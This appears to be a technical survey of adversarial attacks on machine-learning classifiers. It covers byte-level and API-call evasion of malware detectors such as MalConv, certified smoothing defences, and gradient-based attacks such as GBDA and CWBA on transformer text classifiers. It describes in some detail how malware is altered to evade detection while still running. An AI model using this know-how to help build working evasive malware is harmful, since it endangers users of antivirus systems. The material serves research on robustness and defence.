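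Malware is software written to do harm. A static detector judges whether a program is malware by examining its file without running it. In 2017, Raff and colleagues published MalConv, a neural network that does this from the file's raw bytes. It has since become a common target in research on attacks.

MalConv reads up to two million bytes and pads shorter files. A table maps each of the 256 byte values to an embedding of eight numbers. Convolutional filters then process the file in windows of about 500 bytes. The network keeps only each filter's highest output across the file, and its last layers turn these outputs into a probability that the file is malicious.

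The detector keeps only each filter's highest value, which limits what an attacker can do by adding bytes at the end of a file. The new bytes can raise a filter's value but can't lower it, except possibly by replacing padding. They can mislead the detector only because raising some filters' values lowers the probability it assigns to malware. Kreuk and colleagues plotted the average filter response along one file and found that the peak moved to the added bytes after their attack.

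### Behaviour in place of meaning

The numbers that represent bytes are arbitrary labels, like those that represent words. A reader can usually understand a sentence with one wrong word, but one wrong byte in an instruction can crash a program or change what it does. No human reader has to judge whether the two files are similar, so the altered file can look completely different as long as it behaves the same way.

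Dasgupta and Osman (2021), in *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries*, write the attacker's task as

minimise n(φ) subject to C(B) = 1, C(B′) = 0 and f(B′) = f(B), where B′ = φ(B)

Here B is the original file, φ is the alteration, and n(φ) is the number of bytes it changes, adds or removes. C is the detector's verdict, where 1 means malware, and f is what the program does. Dasgupta and Osman note that many attacks don't try to minimise n(φ).

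The last condition is the hardest to check, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. Some researchers therefore change only bytes that should not affect execution. Others run the altered program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and discard it if its behaviour has changed. This test can miss changes that do not appear during those runs.

### Why the original attacks would not scale

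Greedy Attack's masking stage evaluates the model once per feature. Ranking the positions in a file of 2²⁰ bytes therefore takes 1,048,576 evaluations, compared with 400 for a film review. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 malware detectors, and its speed score for MalConv corresponds to about 0.02 seconds per file without a graphics card. At that speed, the ranking would take about six hours. Choosing replacements for 10,000 bytes from all 256 values would take another 2.56 million evaluations, or about 14 hours.

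Most positions in the ranking would probably be tied. The number of weights in the benchmark's version of MalConv is consistent with a network of 128 filters, each reading 512 bytes at a time. The file has 2,048 such windows, and at most 128 of them (about 6%) can hold a filter's highest value. Masking a byte in any other window leaves the output unchanged unless it raises a filter's value there above that filter's current maximum. The positions that score highly may contain instructions that the attacker can't change.

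Gumbel Attack needs no evaluations once its networks are trained, but its perturber would have to produce a table of 2²⁰ × 256 (about 268 million) numbers for each file. Both attacks would also need a list of bytes that are safe to change. That list would already solve much of the problem of choosing positions, so the attacker would mainly need to choose values.

### Following the gradient to a real byte

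Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, change only bytes added after the end of the program. The added bytes start with random values, and the attack then improves them one at a time. Let z be the current byte's embedding, and let n be the direction, scaled to length 1, in which the probability of malware falls fastest. For every byte value i, with embedding mᵢ, the attack computes

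sᵢ = n·(mᵢ − z)

dᵢ = ‖mᵢ − (z + sᵢn)‖

The number sᵢ is how far the byte lies in the helpful direction, and dᵢ is how far it lies to the side. Among the bytes with a positive sᵢ, the attack picks the one with the smallest dᵢ. It goes through all the added bytes up to 20 times, stopping early if the probability of malware drops below 50%.

Kreuk and colleagues instead use repeated gradient steps to shift the embeddings of all the added bytes together. They stop when the detector classifies the file as benign, then replace each shifted embedding with the nearest real byte.

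The two rules can choose different bytes. In this two-dimensional example, the current byte is at (0, 0) and the helpful direction is (1, 0).

| Byte | Embedding | s | d | Distance after a step of 0.5 | Distance after a step of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A | (0.2, 0.05) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B | (1.5, 0.3) | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| C | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

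Kolosnjaji and colleagues' rule picks A, which lies almost exactly in the right direction but makes little progress. Snapping to the nearest byte gives A after the short step and B after the long one. *HotFlip*'s estimate is proportional to s, so it would pick B at once. Kolosnjaji and colleagues' rule has no step that could be too short. If the gradient stays the same, its second pass moves from A to B.

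Snapping causes less trouble with bytes than with words, because MalConv's embeddings have only eight dimensions. The cosine between a random step and the direction of a given neighbour is typically about 0.35, so the step crosses the halfway line once it is 1.4 times as long as the distance to that neighbour. In 300 dimensions, it would have to be nearly nine times as long.

### Checking the reported evasion rates

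The evasion rate is the share of malicious files that a detector calls harmless. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) lists rates of 60% for Kolosnjaji and colleagues, with less than 1% of the bytes changed, and 99% for Kreuk and colleagues. Both rates match the original papers but need qualification.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked 200 malicious files and reached a 60% evasion rate by adding 10,000 bytes to each. Adding random bytes had little effect. The "less than 1%" is relative to the one million bytes that their version of MalConv reads, and 10,000 is exactly 1% of that. Relative to the file itself, the addition is larger, for example 10% for a program of 100,000 bytes.

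Their detector was also fairly weak. They trained it on about 6,600 files, and before any attack it missed an average of 15% of the malware in the test sets. They chose the 200 files at random and do not mention excluding files the detector already missed. They acknowledge that the small data set and the shorter input may have made evasion easier. On the other hand, they had to make their changes at the end of a file, where the gradient was much smaller than near the start.

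Kreuk and colleagues added fewer than 1,000 bytes per file and report evasion rates of 99.21% and 98.83% for two versions of the gradient step, though their paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which version. Adding more bytes, up to 2,500, worked no better. When they moved bytes made for one file into another, 75% of the resulting files still evaded the detector.

The training data used by Kreuk and colleagues may have made their detector easier to evade. The malicious files came from a Microsoft collection that had removed the headers, the part at the start of a file that tells the operating system how to load it. The harmless files came from ordinary software and presumably still had theirs. A detector trained on this mixture could learn to treat a header as a sign of harmless software. Kreuk and colleagues then tested their attack on malware with intact headers, which such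 a detector might already tend to classify as harmless.

### Yes/no lists of system calls

Some detectors take a summary of the program as input instead of its bytes. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe each program by 22,761 yes/no entries, one for each API call in their collection. An API call is a request to other software, such as asking Windows to open a file. The attacker may add calls but not remove any, because the program may need the ones it has. A program with c calls therefore has 2²²⁷⁶¹⁻ᶜ permitted versions.

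Two of their four attacks relax each entry to a number between 0 and 1, take 50 gradient steps of 0.02, and round the result. One rounds at a fixed threshold. The other draws a random threshold for each entry, so an entry at 0.3 has a 30% chance of becoming 1. The third attack adds all the calls with large slopes at once and repeats this up to 50 times. The fourth is greedy and adds at most one call per step.

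The detector missed 8.1% of the unaltered malware. It missed 99.7% after each of the first three attacks, but only 41.7% after the greedy one. This may be due to a flaw in the greedy attack's formula, which selects the most damaging change among all the entries, including calls that the program already has. If that change is to remove an existing call, the ban on removals cancels it. The next step then starts from the same list and makes the same choice, so the attack makes no further progress.

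Two other results fit this explanation. An earlier, similar attack by Grosse and colleagues also reached 99.7%. When Al-Dujaili and colleagues used their greedy attack to produce extra training examples, it yielded almost no new versions of the malware. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence against greedy search.

### Inserting calls with Gumbel-softmax

*Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms* (Hu and Tan, 2017) attacks recurrent networks that read the sequence of API calls a program makes while running. The attack only inserts calls, and it needs no access to the detector beyond its verdicts.

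The attack trains two networks together. After each call in the original sequence, the generator gives a probability to every call that it could insert and to a "null" option that inserts nothing. The substitute learns to imitate the attacked detector and supplies the gradients. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator draws real insertions for a batch of malware, and also produces Gumbel-softmax mixtures in the same places.
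2. The attacked detector judges the sequences with real insertions.
3. The substitute reads the mixtures and learns to predict those verdicts. It also learns from the verdicts on harmless programs.
4. The generator adjusts its weights to lower the substitute's probability of malware.

The generator minimises

L = log p − γ·(average probability of "null")

where p is the substitute's probability of malware and γ sets how strongly the attack favours short sequences. Unlike Gumbel Attack's fixed k, this lets the network decide how many changes to make.

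Hu and Tan searched for the best temperature between 1 and 100, while Yang and colleagues used 0.5. At high temperatures, the mixtures are spread over many calls and look very different from real insertions. The harmless programs given to the substitute contain no mixtures, so it could learn to recognise malware partly by the presence of mixtures.

The attack still worked in tests where the generator and the detectors were trained on different programs. Six detectors caught between 91% and 94% of the malware in the test set before the attack, but only 0.5% to 12% after it.

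However, the data set had only 180 programs, 70% of them malicious, so the test set contained about 25 malicious programs. One program out of 25 is 4%, but a detection rate of 0.51% requires nearly 200 cases. Hu and Tan must have counted parts of programs or averaged repeated runs, but they don't say which.

They also altered only the recorded sequences and didn't build programs that would make the new calls. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) objects that an inserted call can damage the program, for instance by ending it early. Its own attack modifies the code in a way designed to preserve what the malware does.

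### Do the altered programs still run?

Kolosnjaji and colleagues argue that bytes added after the program's end don't affect it, but they don't report running the altered files to check. Kreuk and colleagues argue similarly, but also report that the files behaved identically before and after the attack, without saying how many they compared. Kozák and colleagues list Kreuk's study among those without such a test, perhaps because they read an earlier version.

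Kozák and colleagues tested several kinds of change that supposedly don't break a program on 100 harmless programs. They chose these because malware can detect a sandbox and hide its usual behaviour. They made one change at a time, using their own software and three published toolkits, and compared each program's sandbox behaviour before and after.

Adding bytes at the end of the file left 99 or 100 programs working, whichever toolkit was used, which supports the argument behind both byte attacks. Other changes were much less reliable. One kind of addition inside the file left 98 programs working when made with Kozák and colleagues' software but only 4 when made with one of the published toolkits, so whether a change breaks a program can depend on how the software implements it.

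The results are worse for attacks on yes/no lists. Al-Dujaili and colleagues assume that adding an API call never harms a program. But when Kozák and colleagues added new calls to the list that a program loads at startup, only 20, 42 or 66 of 100 programs still worked, depending on the software used. An attack with a 99.7% evasion rate on altered lists may therefore have a much lower rate on working programs.

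Even Kozák and colleagues' test is fairly lenient. They ran each file three times and compared three aspects of its behaviour each time. Their published algorithm accepts a file after two matches out of a possible nine, and both could come from the same aspect.

### From a research model to an antivirus product

Success against one research model is weak evidence of success against commercial products. Kozák and colleagues trained an attack by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes to make. The attack evaded its target, a set of decision trees, for 53.84% of the files, but evaded MalConv for only 11.41% and leading antivirus products for 2.31% on average. Random changes evaded the products more often, at 11.65%, so what the attack had learned about its target seems not to have helped against them.

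Other attacks have done better. Kozák and colleagues cite one that evaded commercial products for up to 48.3% of files and another that got past 12 of 70 detectors on average. Products change constantly, so these figures apply only to the versions tested.

One reason for the gap is that commercial products combine several methods. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, describe a typical product as having three layers. The first compares the file with patterns from known malware, which takes hundredths of a second. The second applies a static model, which takes a fraction of a second. If neither classifies the file confidently, the third runs it in a sandbox and examines its behaviour, which often takes several seconds.

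Tests on a single model can therefore understate a product's security, because another layer may catch a file that the model misses. They can also overstate it, because an attacker can concentrate on the files that every layer misses.

Ponte and colleagues built a three-layer system and attacked it with varying amounts of knowledge about how it worked. Attackers who knew more produced more effective attacks. Sending fewer files to the sandbox saved time but made the system easier to evade. They designed their attacks to fool only the first two layers because they found no stable public software for attacking the third.

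### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data and labels them correctly. Al-Dujaili and colleagues write the aim as

minimise over θ: the average of max L(θ, x̄, y), with the maximum over all permitted versions x̄ of x

where θ is the detector's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss. An attack approximates the inner maximum, and the detector then learns from the version that the attack found. Only malware is altered, since authors of harmless software have no reason to disguise it.

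Training with randomised rounding worked best. It cut the evasion rate of the randomised rounding attack from 99.7% to 5.9%, and the rate was at most 7% for the other three attacks. But Grosse and colleagues' attack, which was not used in training, still succeeded 35% of the time. The detector trained with a fixed rounding threshold missed 99.2% of the malware altered by that attack, so adversarial training can fail almost completely against an attack it did not cover.

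It also raised the share of harmless programs that the detector flagged from 8.2% to 11.8%. Even 8.2% would be far too high for an antivirus product. *EXE-Bench* allows a false alarm rate of only 1% for the detectors whose threshold it can adjust.

Dasgupta and Osman mention a study whose researchers warned that their detector, after retraining on attacked examples, might recognise traces of the file-editing software instead of malware.

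### Guarantees from deleting bytes

Certified defences guarantee that no change up to a given size can alter the verdict. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtains such a guarantee through randomised smoothing, which replaces a model's verdict on one input with its usual verdict on randomly altered versions. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with a probability p high enough to remove most of the file, runs MalConv on every copy and takes a vote.

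They measure changes by edit distance, the smallest number of bytes an attacker must insert, delete or replace. Counting differences position by position would not work, because inserting one byte at the start shifts all the others.

The guarantee is easiest to see when an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability pʳ, all r of these bytes disappear from a copy, and the copy is then the same as one made from the original file. If a share μ of the original's copies look malicious, the share for the altered file is at least

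μ − (1 − pʳ)

Huang and colleagues prove that this bound also holds for insertions and deletions. The verdict cannot change while the bound stays above one half. Even if every copy of the original is classified as malicious, this guarantee requires pʳ to be at least 0.5, so the deletion rate limits r. The table compares this limit with their results on one of two data sets.

| Share of bytes deleted | Highest possible r | Median certified r | Accuracy on unaltered files |
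|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | – | – | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

MalConv remained accurate with only one byte in 200 left. The certified sizes are already close to their upper limit, so a more confident detector would increase them very little. Accuracy fell more on the second data set, from 98.9% to 86.9% after deleting 99% of the bytes.

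The defender can get a larger guarantee for malware by flagging a file even when few of its copies look malicious. Huang and colleagues did this at the 99.5% deletion rate and raised the median guarantee for malware to 582 bytes, with the same accuracy. By their formula, this corresponds to flagging a file when about 5% of its copies look malicious.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) objects that these guarantees cover only small changes, while many attacks make larger ones. For example, Kolosnjaji and colleagues added 10,000 bytes. For the guarantee to cover that many, a defender would have to delete about 99.993% of each file, leaving about 73 bytes of a 2²⁰-byte file.

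Smoothing may still help against attacks that make larger changes than the guarantee covers. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks with no limit on the number of changes, and the smoothed detector had the lowest evasion rate for four of them.

### Voting by chunks and other designs

Another kind of smoothing cuts the file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose a file has 32 chunks of 32,768 bytes, and 24 of them are classified as malicious. Adding 10,000 bytes at the end creates one new chunk, so the vote is still at least 24 to 9 for malicious. Adding 2²⁰ bytes instead creates 32 new chunks, and if all of them are classified as harmless, the file passes by 40 votes to 24. Inserting bytes near the start can also shift the contents of every later chunk.

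*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) instead uses functions that can only increase, so adding content to a program can never lower its malware score. This prevents an attacker from hiding malware by adding harmless material, but the guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to remove or disguise the features that raise the score. MalConv lacks this property because raising the output of some of its filters lowers the score. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to groups of features instead of raw bytes, so it can work with many kinds of classifier.

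*EXE-Bench* compares some of these designs on the same data. Ponte and colleagues trained all 30 detectors on files from 2017 or earlier. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The robustness score is roughly the share of attacked malware still detected, averaged over attacks of increasing size, up to megabytes of added content. The times are calculated from the published speed scores.

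| Detector | F1, files up to 2017 | F1, files from 2019–2022 | Robustness | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on hand-designed features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| BBDnn (network on raw bytes) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MalConv with random deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| MalConv with fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

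Neither kind of smoothing improved MalConv's robustness score, even though the smoothed detectors had an advantage. Ponte and colleagues tested them only with files made to fool other models, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computation. The comparison is inexact because the smoothed detectors decide by majority vote, while the others use a threshold set for 1% false alarms. Most of the attacks also made far larger changes than random deletion can certify.

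BBDnn's result suggests that reading raw bytes does not by itself make a model vulnerable. BBDnn was almost as robust as the decision trees, which won the benchmark overall. One possible reason is that it reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, so content added after that point can't affect its classification.

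## A Gumbel-softmax attack on text transformers

Gumbel Attack trains two networks on a collection of texts and then applies them to new ones. Guo and colleagues also used Gumbel-softmax samples, but their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) fits a separate table of token probabilities to each text instead of training a network. They tested it on transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT and today's large language models.

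### A table of probabilities for one text

The table, Θ, has a row for each token in the text and a column for each token in the model's vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and drawing one token from each row produces a text. The attacker adjusts Θ until texts drawn from it tend to fool the model.

This table replaces both of Gumbel Attack's networks. If a token's row gives that token almost all the probability, it stays in place. Otherwise, the row shows what is likely to replace it. The attacker doesn't have to fix a budget k, so one text can receive a single change and another ten. But BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so the table for a 50-token news item needs about 1.5 million numbers, even though most attacks change only a few tokens.

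The entries for the original tokens start at 12 or 15, and all others start at 0. With BERT's vocabulary, a starting value of 12 gives each original token a probability of 84%, so a draw from a 50-token text changes about eight tokens. A starting value of 15 gives a probability of 99%, or about one changed token in every two draws.

The attacker then adjusts the table 100 times, feeding the model ten Gumbel-softmax samples each time. The softmax has almost no slope when one token holds nearly all the probability, so ordinary gradient steps would be tiny. Guo and colleagues used Adam, a training method that divides each step by the gradient's recent size. At their settings, an entry can move by about 0.3 per step, or 30 in total, which is enough to overcome the head start.

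### Fooling the model while keeping the text readable

The attacker lowers the average, over the samples, of

L = ℓ + λ_lm·NLL + λ_sim·(1 − R)

where ℓ measures how far the model is from an error, NLL how unlikely the wording is, and R how close the meaning is to the original. The two λ values set the weight of each penalty.

The first term is the margin loss:

ℓ = max(φ_y − max φ_k + κ, 0), with the inner maximum over all classes k other than y

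Here φ_y is the model's score for the correct class before it converts scores into probabilities, and κ is a safety margin of 3, 5 or 10. Suppose a news item scores 6.0 for "World" (the correct class) and 2.5 for "Business", its closest rival. With κ = 5, the loss is 8.5, and it reaches 0 once "Business" leads by 5. After that, only the penalties for unnatural wording and changed meaning affect the table. The objective in Gumbel Attack has no such stopping point. The margin also leaves some room for the error introduced when real tokens replace mixtures.

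The fluency penalty is the sum of −log p over the text, where p is the probability a language model gives each token based on the tokens before it. For a mixture of tokens, the penalty is the average of their penalties, weighted by their shares of the mixture. If the language model gives "computers" a probability of 30% after "personal" and "consumers" 2%, their penalties are 1.20 and 3.91, and a mixture of 60% "computers" and 40% "consumers" has a penalty of 2.29.

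The similarity score R is BERTScore, which matches each original token with the most similar token in the new text. It compares embeddings that depend on the surrounding words, and gives rare words more weight.

In one news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the attack without the fluency penalty produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the penalty, it produced real words but changed the text to describe talks with Barcelona.

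### Drawing until one text works

GBDA narrows the gap between mixtures and real tokens by drawing many real texts from the finished table and stopping at the first one that the model misclassifies. Rounding the earlier mixture of 70% "good" and 30% "bad" always gives "good", but sampling from it gives "bad" 30% of the time. If each draw succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in N draws is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ.

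| Chance per draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, only mixtures fool the model, as with the two words whose embeddings were 2 and −2, so more draws can't help. More draws also help less when several changes must occur together, because GBDA draws each token independently. If an attack needs three particular replacements and each has a probability of 30%, only 2.7% of draws contain all three, so the attacker needs 37 draws on average.

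The draws take little computation compared with fitting the table. Fitting uses 100 adjustments with ten samples each, which requires 1,000 evaluations and 1,000 gradient computations, and each sample also passes through the language model and the similarity model. Guo and colleagues then allow up to 100 draws, with one evaluation each and no gradient computation. They report about 20 seconds per text in total, so 1,000 texts take about five and a half hours.

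### Results with full access

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per task on BERT, GPT-2 and the multilingual XLM, all transformers from 2019 or earlier. The table shows each classifier's accuracy before and after the attack. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers, unlike the "accuracy" in Yang and colleagues' tests.

| Task | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
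| Yelp reviews | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |
| DBPedia articles | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |

They also tested the attack on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 76–85% to 1–14%.

These figures are hard to compare with those for Greedy Attack, which had a fixed budget of changes and was tested on much smaller classifiers. GBDA has no limit on the number of changes and can replace a token with any other in the vocabulary.

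### Results on other models

The attacker can draw as many different texts as they want from the finished table, which helps with transfer. Guo and colleagues fitted tables to GPT-2 and tried up to 1,000 draws per text on BERT. At this stage the attacker needs only BERT's predicted label, while the three rival attacks need its class probabilities. Two of them, BERT-Attack and BAE, use a language model to propose replacement words. The reported similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings of the original and altered texts.

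| Attack on BERT | AG's News: accuracy | Queries | Similarity | IMDB: accuracy | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, fitted to GPT-2 | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 | 8.5% | 116 | 0.92 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 | 11.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| BAE | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 | 24.0% | 592 | 0.95 |
| TextFooler | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 | 13.6% | 1,134 | 0.86 |

GBDA lowered accuracy the most, but BAE stayed closer to the original texts. The query counts leave out the work of fitting the tables, which is reasonable if the attacker's only constraint is access to BERT.

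Most of GBDA's queries probably went to texts on which it failed. If the 8.8% of news items on which it failed used all 1,000 draws, they account for 88 of the average 107 queries, and the successful attacks needed about 21 each. Similarly, in all 21 transfer results that Guo and colleagues report, the average is between 9 and 31 queries above what the failures alone would contribute. An attacker who gave up much earlier would save most of the queries and lose few successes.

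Tables fitted to GPT-2 also worked on three other transformers, reducing accuracy on IMDB to 13.1% for ALBERT, 17.4% for RoBERTa and 12.1% for XLNet. Part of this success comes from larger changes to the text. On Yelp reviews, the transferred attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 4.7% for the attack with full access, but similarity was 0.83 instead of 0.92. Guo and colleagues found that a smaller similarity penalty made the changes more aggressive and helped them transfer.

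### The shared vocabulary

The attacker still needs gradients from the model used to fit the table. The language model and the similarity model must share that model's vocabulary because they take the same mixtures as input. BERT is not built to predict the next token, so Guo and colleagues had to train a separate language model with BERT's vocabulary before attacking BERT.

The final target can use any vocabulary because it receives ordinary text. But even the original model may split that text differently. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the model then splits into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed this way. If such errors were spread evenly, 64% of 50-token texts would contain at least one. Guo and colleagues calculated all their accuracy figures after this second split, so those figures already include any loss of effectiveness it caused.

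### What a similarity score can miss

One of the successful attacks printed for MNLI is probably not an adversarial example. The first sentence says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official limits, and the second says, "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water." A BERT-style classifier should answer "contradiction". GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the answer changed to "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first). But the new sentence doesn't deny that limits exist, so "contradiction" is no longer the right answer.

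BERTScore penalises such a change very little. Suppose the sentence's 11 words have equal weight, ten match perfectly, and "no" has a similarity of 0.6 to its best match. R is then 0.964, and with λ_sim = 50 the penalty is 1.8, less than a typical gain in the margin loss. The actual penalty may be smaller, because "no" is a common word and BERTScore gives common words less weight.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, describe the general problem as a disagreement between two models. For a small change u to the mixtures, let uᵀAu be the squared distance that the classifier's internal representation moves, and uᵀBu the squared distance that the similarity model's representation moves. Their "attackability index" is the largest possible ratio:

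λ* = max over u of (uᵀAu)/(uᵀBu)

Suppose a unit step in one direction moves the classifier by 2 and the similarity model by 1, while a unit step in another moves them by 1 and 0.1. The squared ratios are 4 and 100. If the similarity model may move by at most 0.1, the first direction moves the classifier by 0.2 and the second by 1. The attacker should choose the second, even though the classifier is less sensitive to it. If a direction doesn't move the similarity model at all, the ratio has no upper limit. The theory covers only small changes, whereas replacing a token is a jump, so the index can help locate weak points but doesn't measure actual attacks.

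Newer automatic checks also miss many changes in meaning. Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA*, used GBDA as a baseline in attacks on models that mark the part of an image described by a text. They compared automatic checks with their own hand labels for 310 pairs of original and altered texts. The best check combined a large language model with filters for punctuation and embedding similarity, but about a third of the paraphrases it accepted were invalid according to the human labels. They also note that GBDA can only replace tokens, which rules out most ways of rephrasing a sentence.

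### A version that changes characters

Gradients can't guide misspellings directly, because a transformer reads tokens and has no gradient for individual characters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, get around this by swapping pieces of words. Their attack, CWBA, has three steps:

1. Rank the words by the size of the gradient.
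2. Split each of the top words into at least three pieces, with the first and last pieces as long as possible.
3. Use Gumbel-softmax mixtures to choose new middle pieces.

In one news item, this turned "economy" into "econ0my". The attack starts with two words and adds more, up to 15, until it succeeds. Two penalties keep the new pieces similar to the old ones in length and appearance. To measure similarity in appearance, Liu and colleagues made an image of every token and used a vision network to compare the images.

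The fitting objective also accounts for the gap between mixtures and real tokens. It adds the margin loss of the mixture to that of its most heavily weighted token, so a mixture scores well only if that token also works.

On AG's News, CWBA reduced BERT's accuracy to 3.2%, compared with 3.5% in Liu and colleagues' run of GBDA. With 1,000 texts, this difference is well within chance, and GBDA reached 2.5% in its original paper. CWBA made far fewer changes, with about 17 character edits per text compared with 76 for GBDA. The reported figure of six queries per text is misleading because it leaves out the 300 gradient steps for each number of words the attack tries.

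Most of CWBA's success depends on choosing the right words. When it chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 54.2%, compared with 3.2% under the full attack. Removing both penalties lowered accuracy to 2.4% but more than doubled the number of edits.

Human readers classified 90.3% of the original news items correctly and 80.8% of the altered ones. They could restore 82.4% of the misspelled words. Training BERT on altered texts raised its accuracy under the attack from 3.2% to 60.3%, so a defender who expects these misspellings can block many of them.

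### Larger classifiers

There is little direct evidence on whether GBDA would work against much larger classifiers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models with up to 14 billion weights as classifiers, but attacked them with other methods. Their main method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, much as *HotFlip* does, and then tests them on the model. It added ten tokens to the end of each text and changed only those.

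Larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. On IMDB reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, which has 7.6 million weights, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which has about 12 billion. But on spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. For the newer Qwen2.5 models, size helped on only some tasks. The success rate rose steadily as the attacker used more computation.

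These results suggest that large classifiers remain vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, but GBDA may no longer be the best of these attacks. *Claudini* (2026) compares such methods on the neutral task of making models with 2 to 8 billion weights produce random tokens. It reports an average loss of 11.0 for GBDA, 4.43 for GCG, and 4.44 and 4.47 for two newer relaxations.

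## A relaxation tested against greedy search, and used for defence

Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, also fit a table of probabilities to each input, but they attacked gene sequences and security logs as well as text. Their attack, PCAA, fooled classifiers more often than the greedy search they compared it with, which was a slower variant of Greedy Attack. They did not test Gumbel Attack. They also used PCAA to train classifiers that are harder to fool.

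### A penalty for changing too much

As in GBDA, the table has one row of probabilities for each feature. The attacker looks for the table π that solves

maximise over π: the average of L(f(x′), y) over draws x′ from π, subject to Pr(D(x′, x) > k) ≤ δ

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct answer, D is the number of changed features, k is the budget and δ is a small probability. The draws should have a high loss on average and rarely exceed the budget.

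A count of changes has no useful gradient, so Xu and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty. If qᵢ is the probability that feature i keeps its original value, the attacker maximises

average loss − λ·max(Σᵢ(−log qᵢ) − ζ, 0)

where ζ is the amount of change that carries no penalty and λ sets how steeply the penalty rises after that. Gumbel-softmax samples supply the gradients.

Xu and colleagues treat the sum as an approximation to the number of changed features. Because the attacker draws each feature independently, the sum equals −log of the probability that a draw changes nothing. It is never less than the average number of changes, so limiting the sum also limits that average. But tables that make about one change on average can have very different sums.

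| Table | Average changes | Sum | Chance of more than one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features, each kept with probability 90% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 26% |
| Two features, each kept with probability 50% | 1.00 | 1.39 | 25% |
| One feature, kept with probability 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0% |

An attacker with a budget of one change would want the last table, which has by far the largest sum. It is therefore hard to know in advance which ζ suits a given budget. Xu and colleagues run the attack with several values of ζ, draw 100 inputs for each, and count a success if any of these inputs fools the classifier within the budget.

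### What each attack costs

The four rival attacks first choose k features and then choose their new values. In the table, d is the number of features and m is the number of values each can take. (Xu and colleagues use n, d and ε for what are here d, m and k, so they write the greedy cost as O(nd + εd).)

| Attack | How it chooses features | How it chooses values | Model evaluations per input |
|---|---|---|---|
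| Search Attack | tries every value of every feature | every combination | O(dm + mᵏ) |
| "Greedy Attack" | tries every value of every feature | one feature at a time | O(dm + km) |
| Gradient-guided search | one gradient | every combination | O(1 + mᵏ) |
| Gradient-guided greedy | one gradient | one feature at a time | O(1 + km) |
| PCAA | – | – | C·O(1) |

The constant C is the number of gradient steps times the number of samples per step. With GBDA's settings, C would be 1,000, and the attacker repeats all these gradient computations for every ζ.

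Xu and colleagues use the name Greedy Attack for a different search from the one Yang and colleagues published. Yang's Algorithm 1 masks each feature once, which takes d + km evaluations. Xu's variant tries every value of every feature before choosing any, which takes dm + km. The difference is largest for long inputs, as these figures for five changes show.

| Data | Features | Values per feature | Algorithm 1 | Variant |
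|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security logs | 20 | 1,103 | 5,535 | 27,575 |
| News item of 279 characters | 279 | 70 | 629 | 19,880 |
| Gene fragment | 60 | 5 | 85 | 325 |

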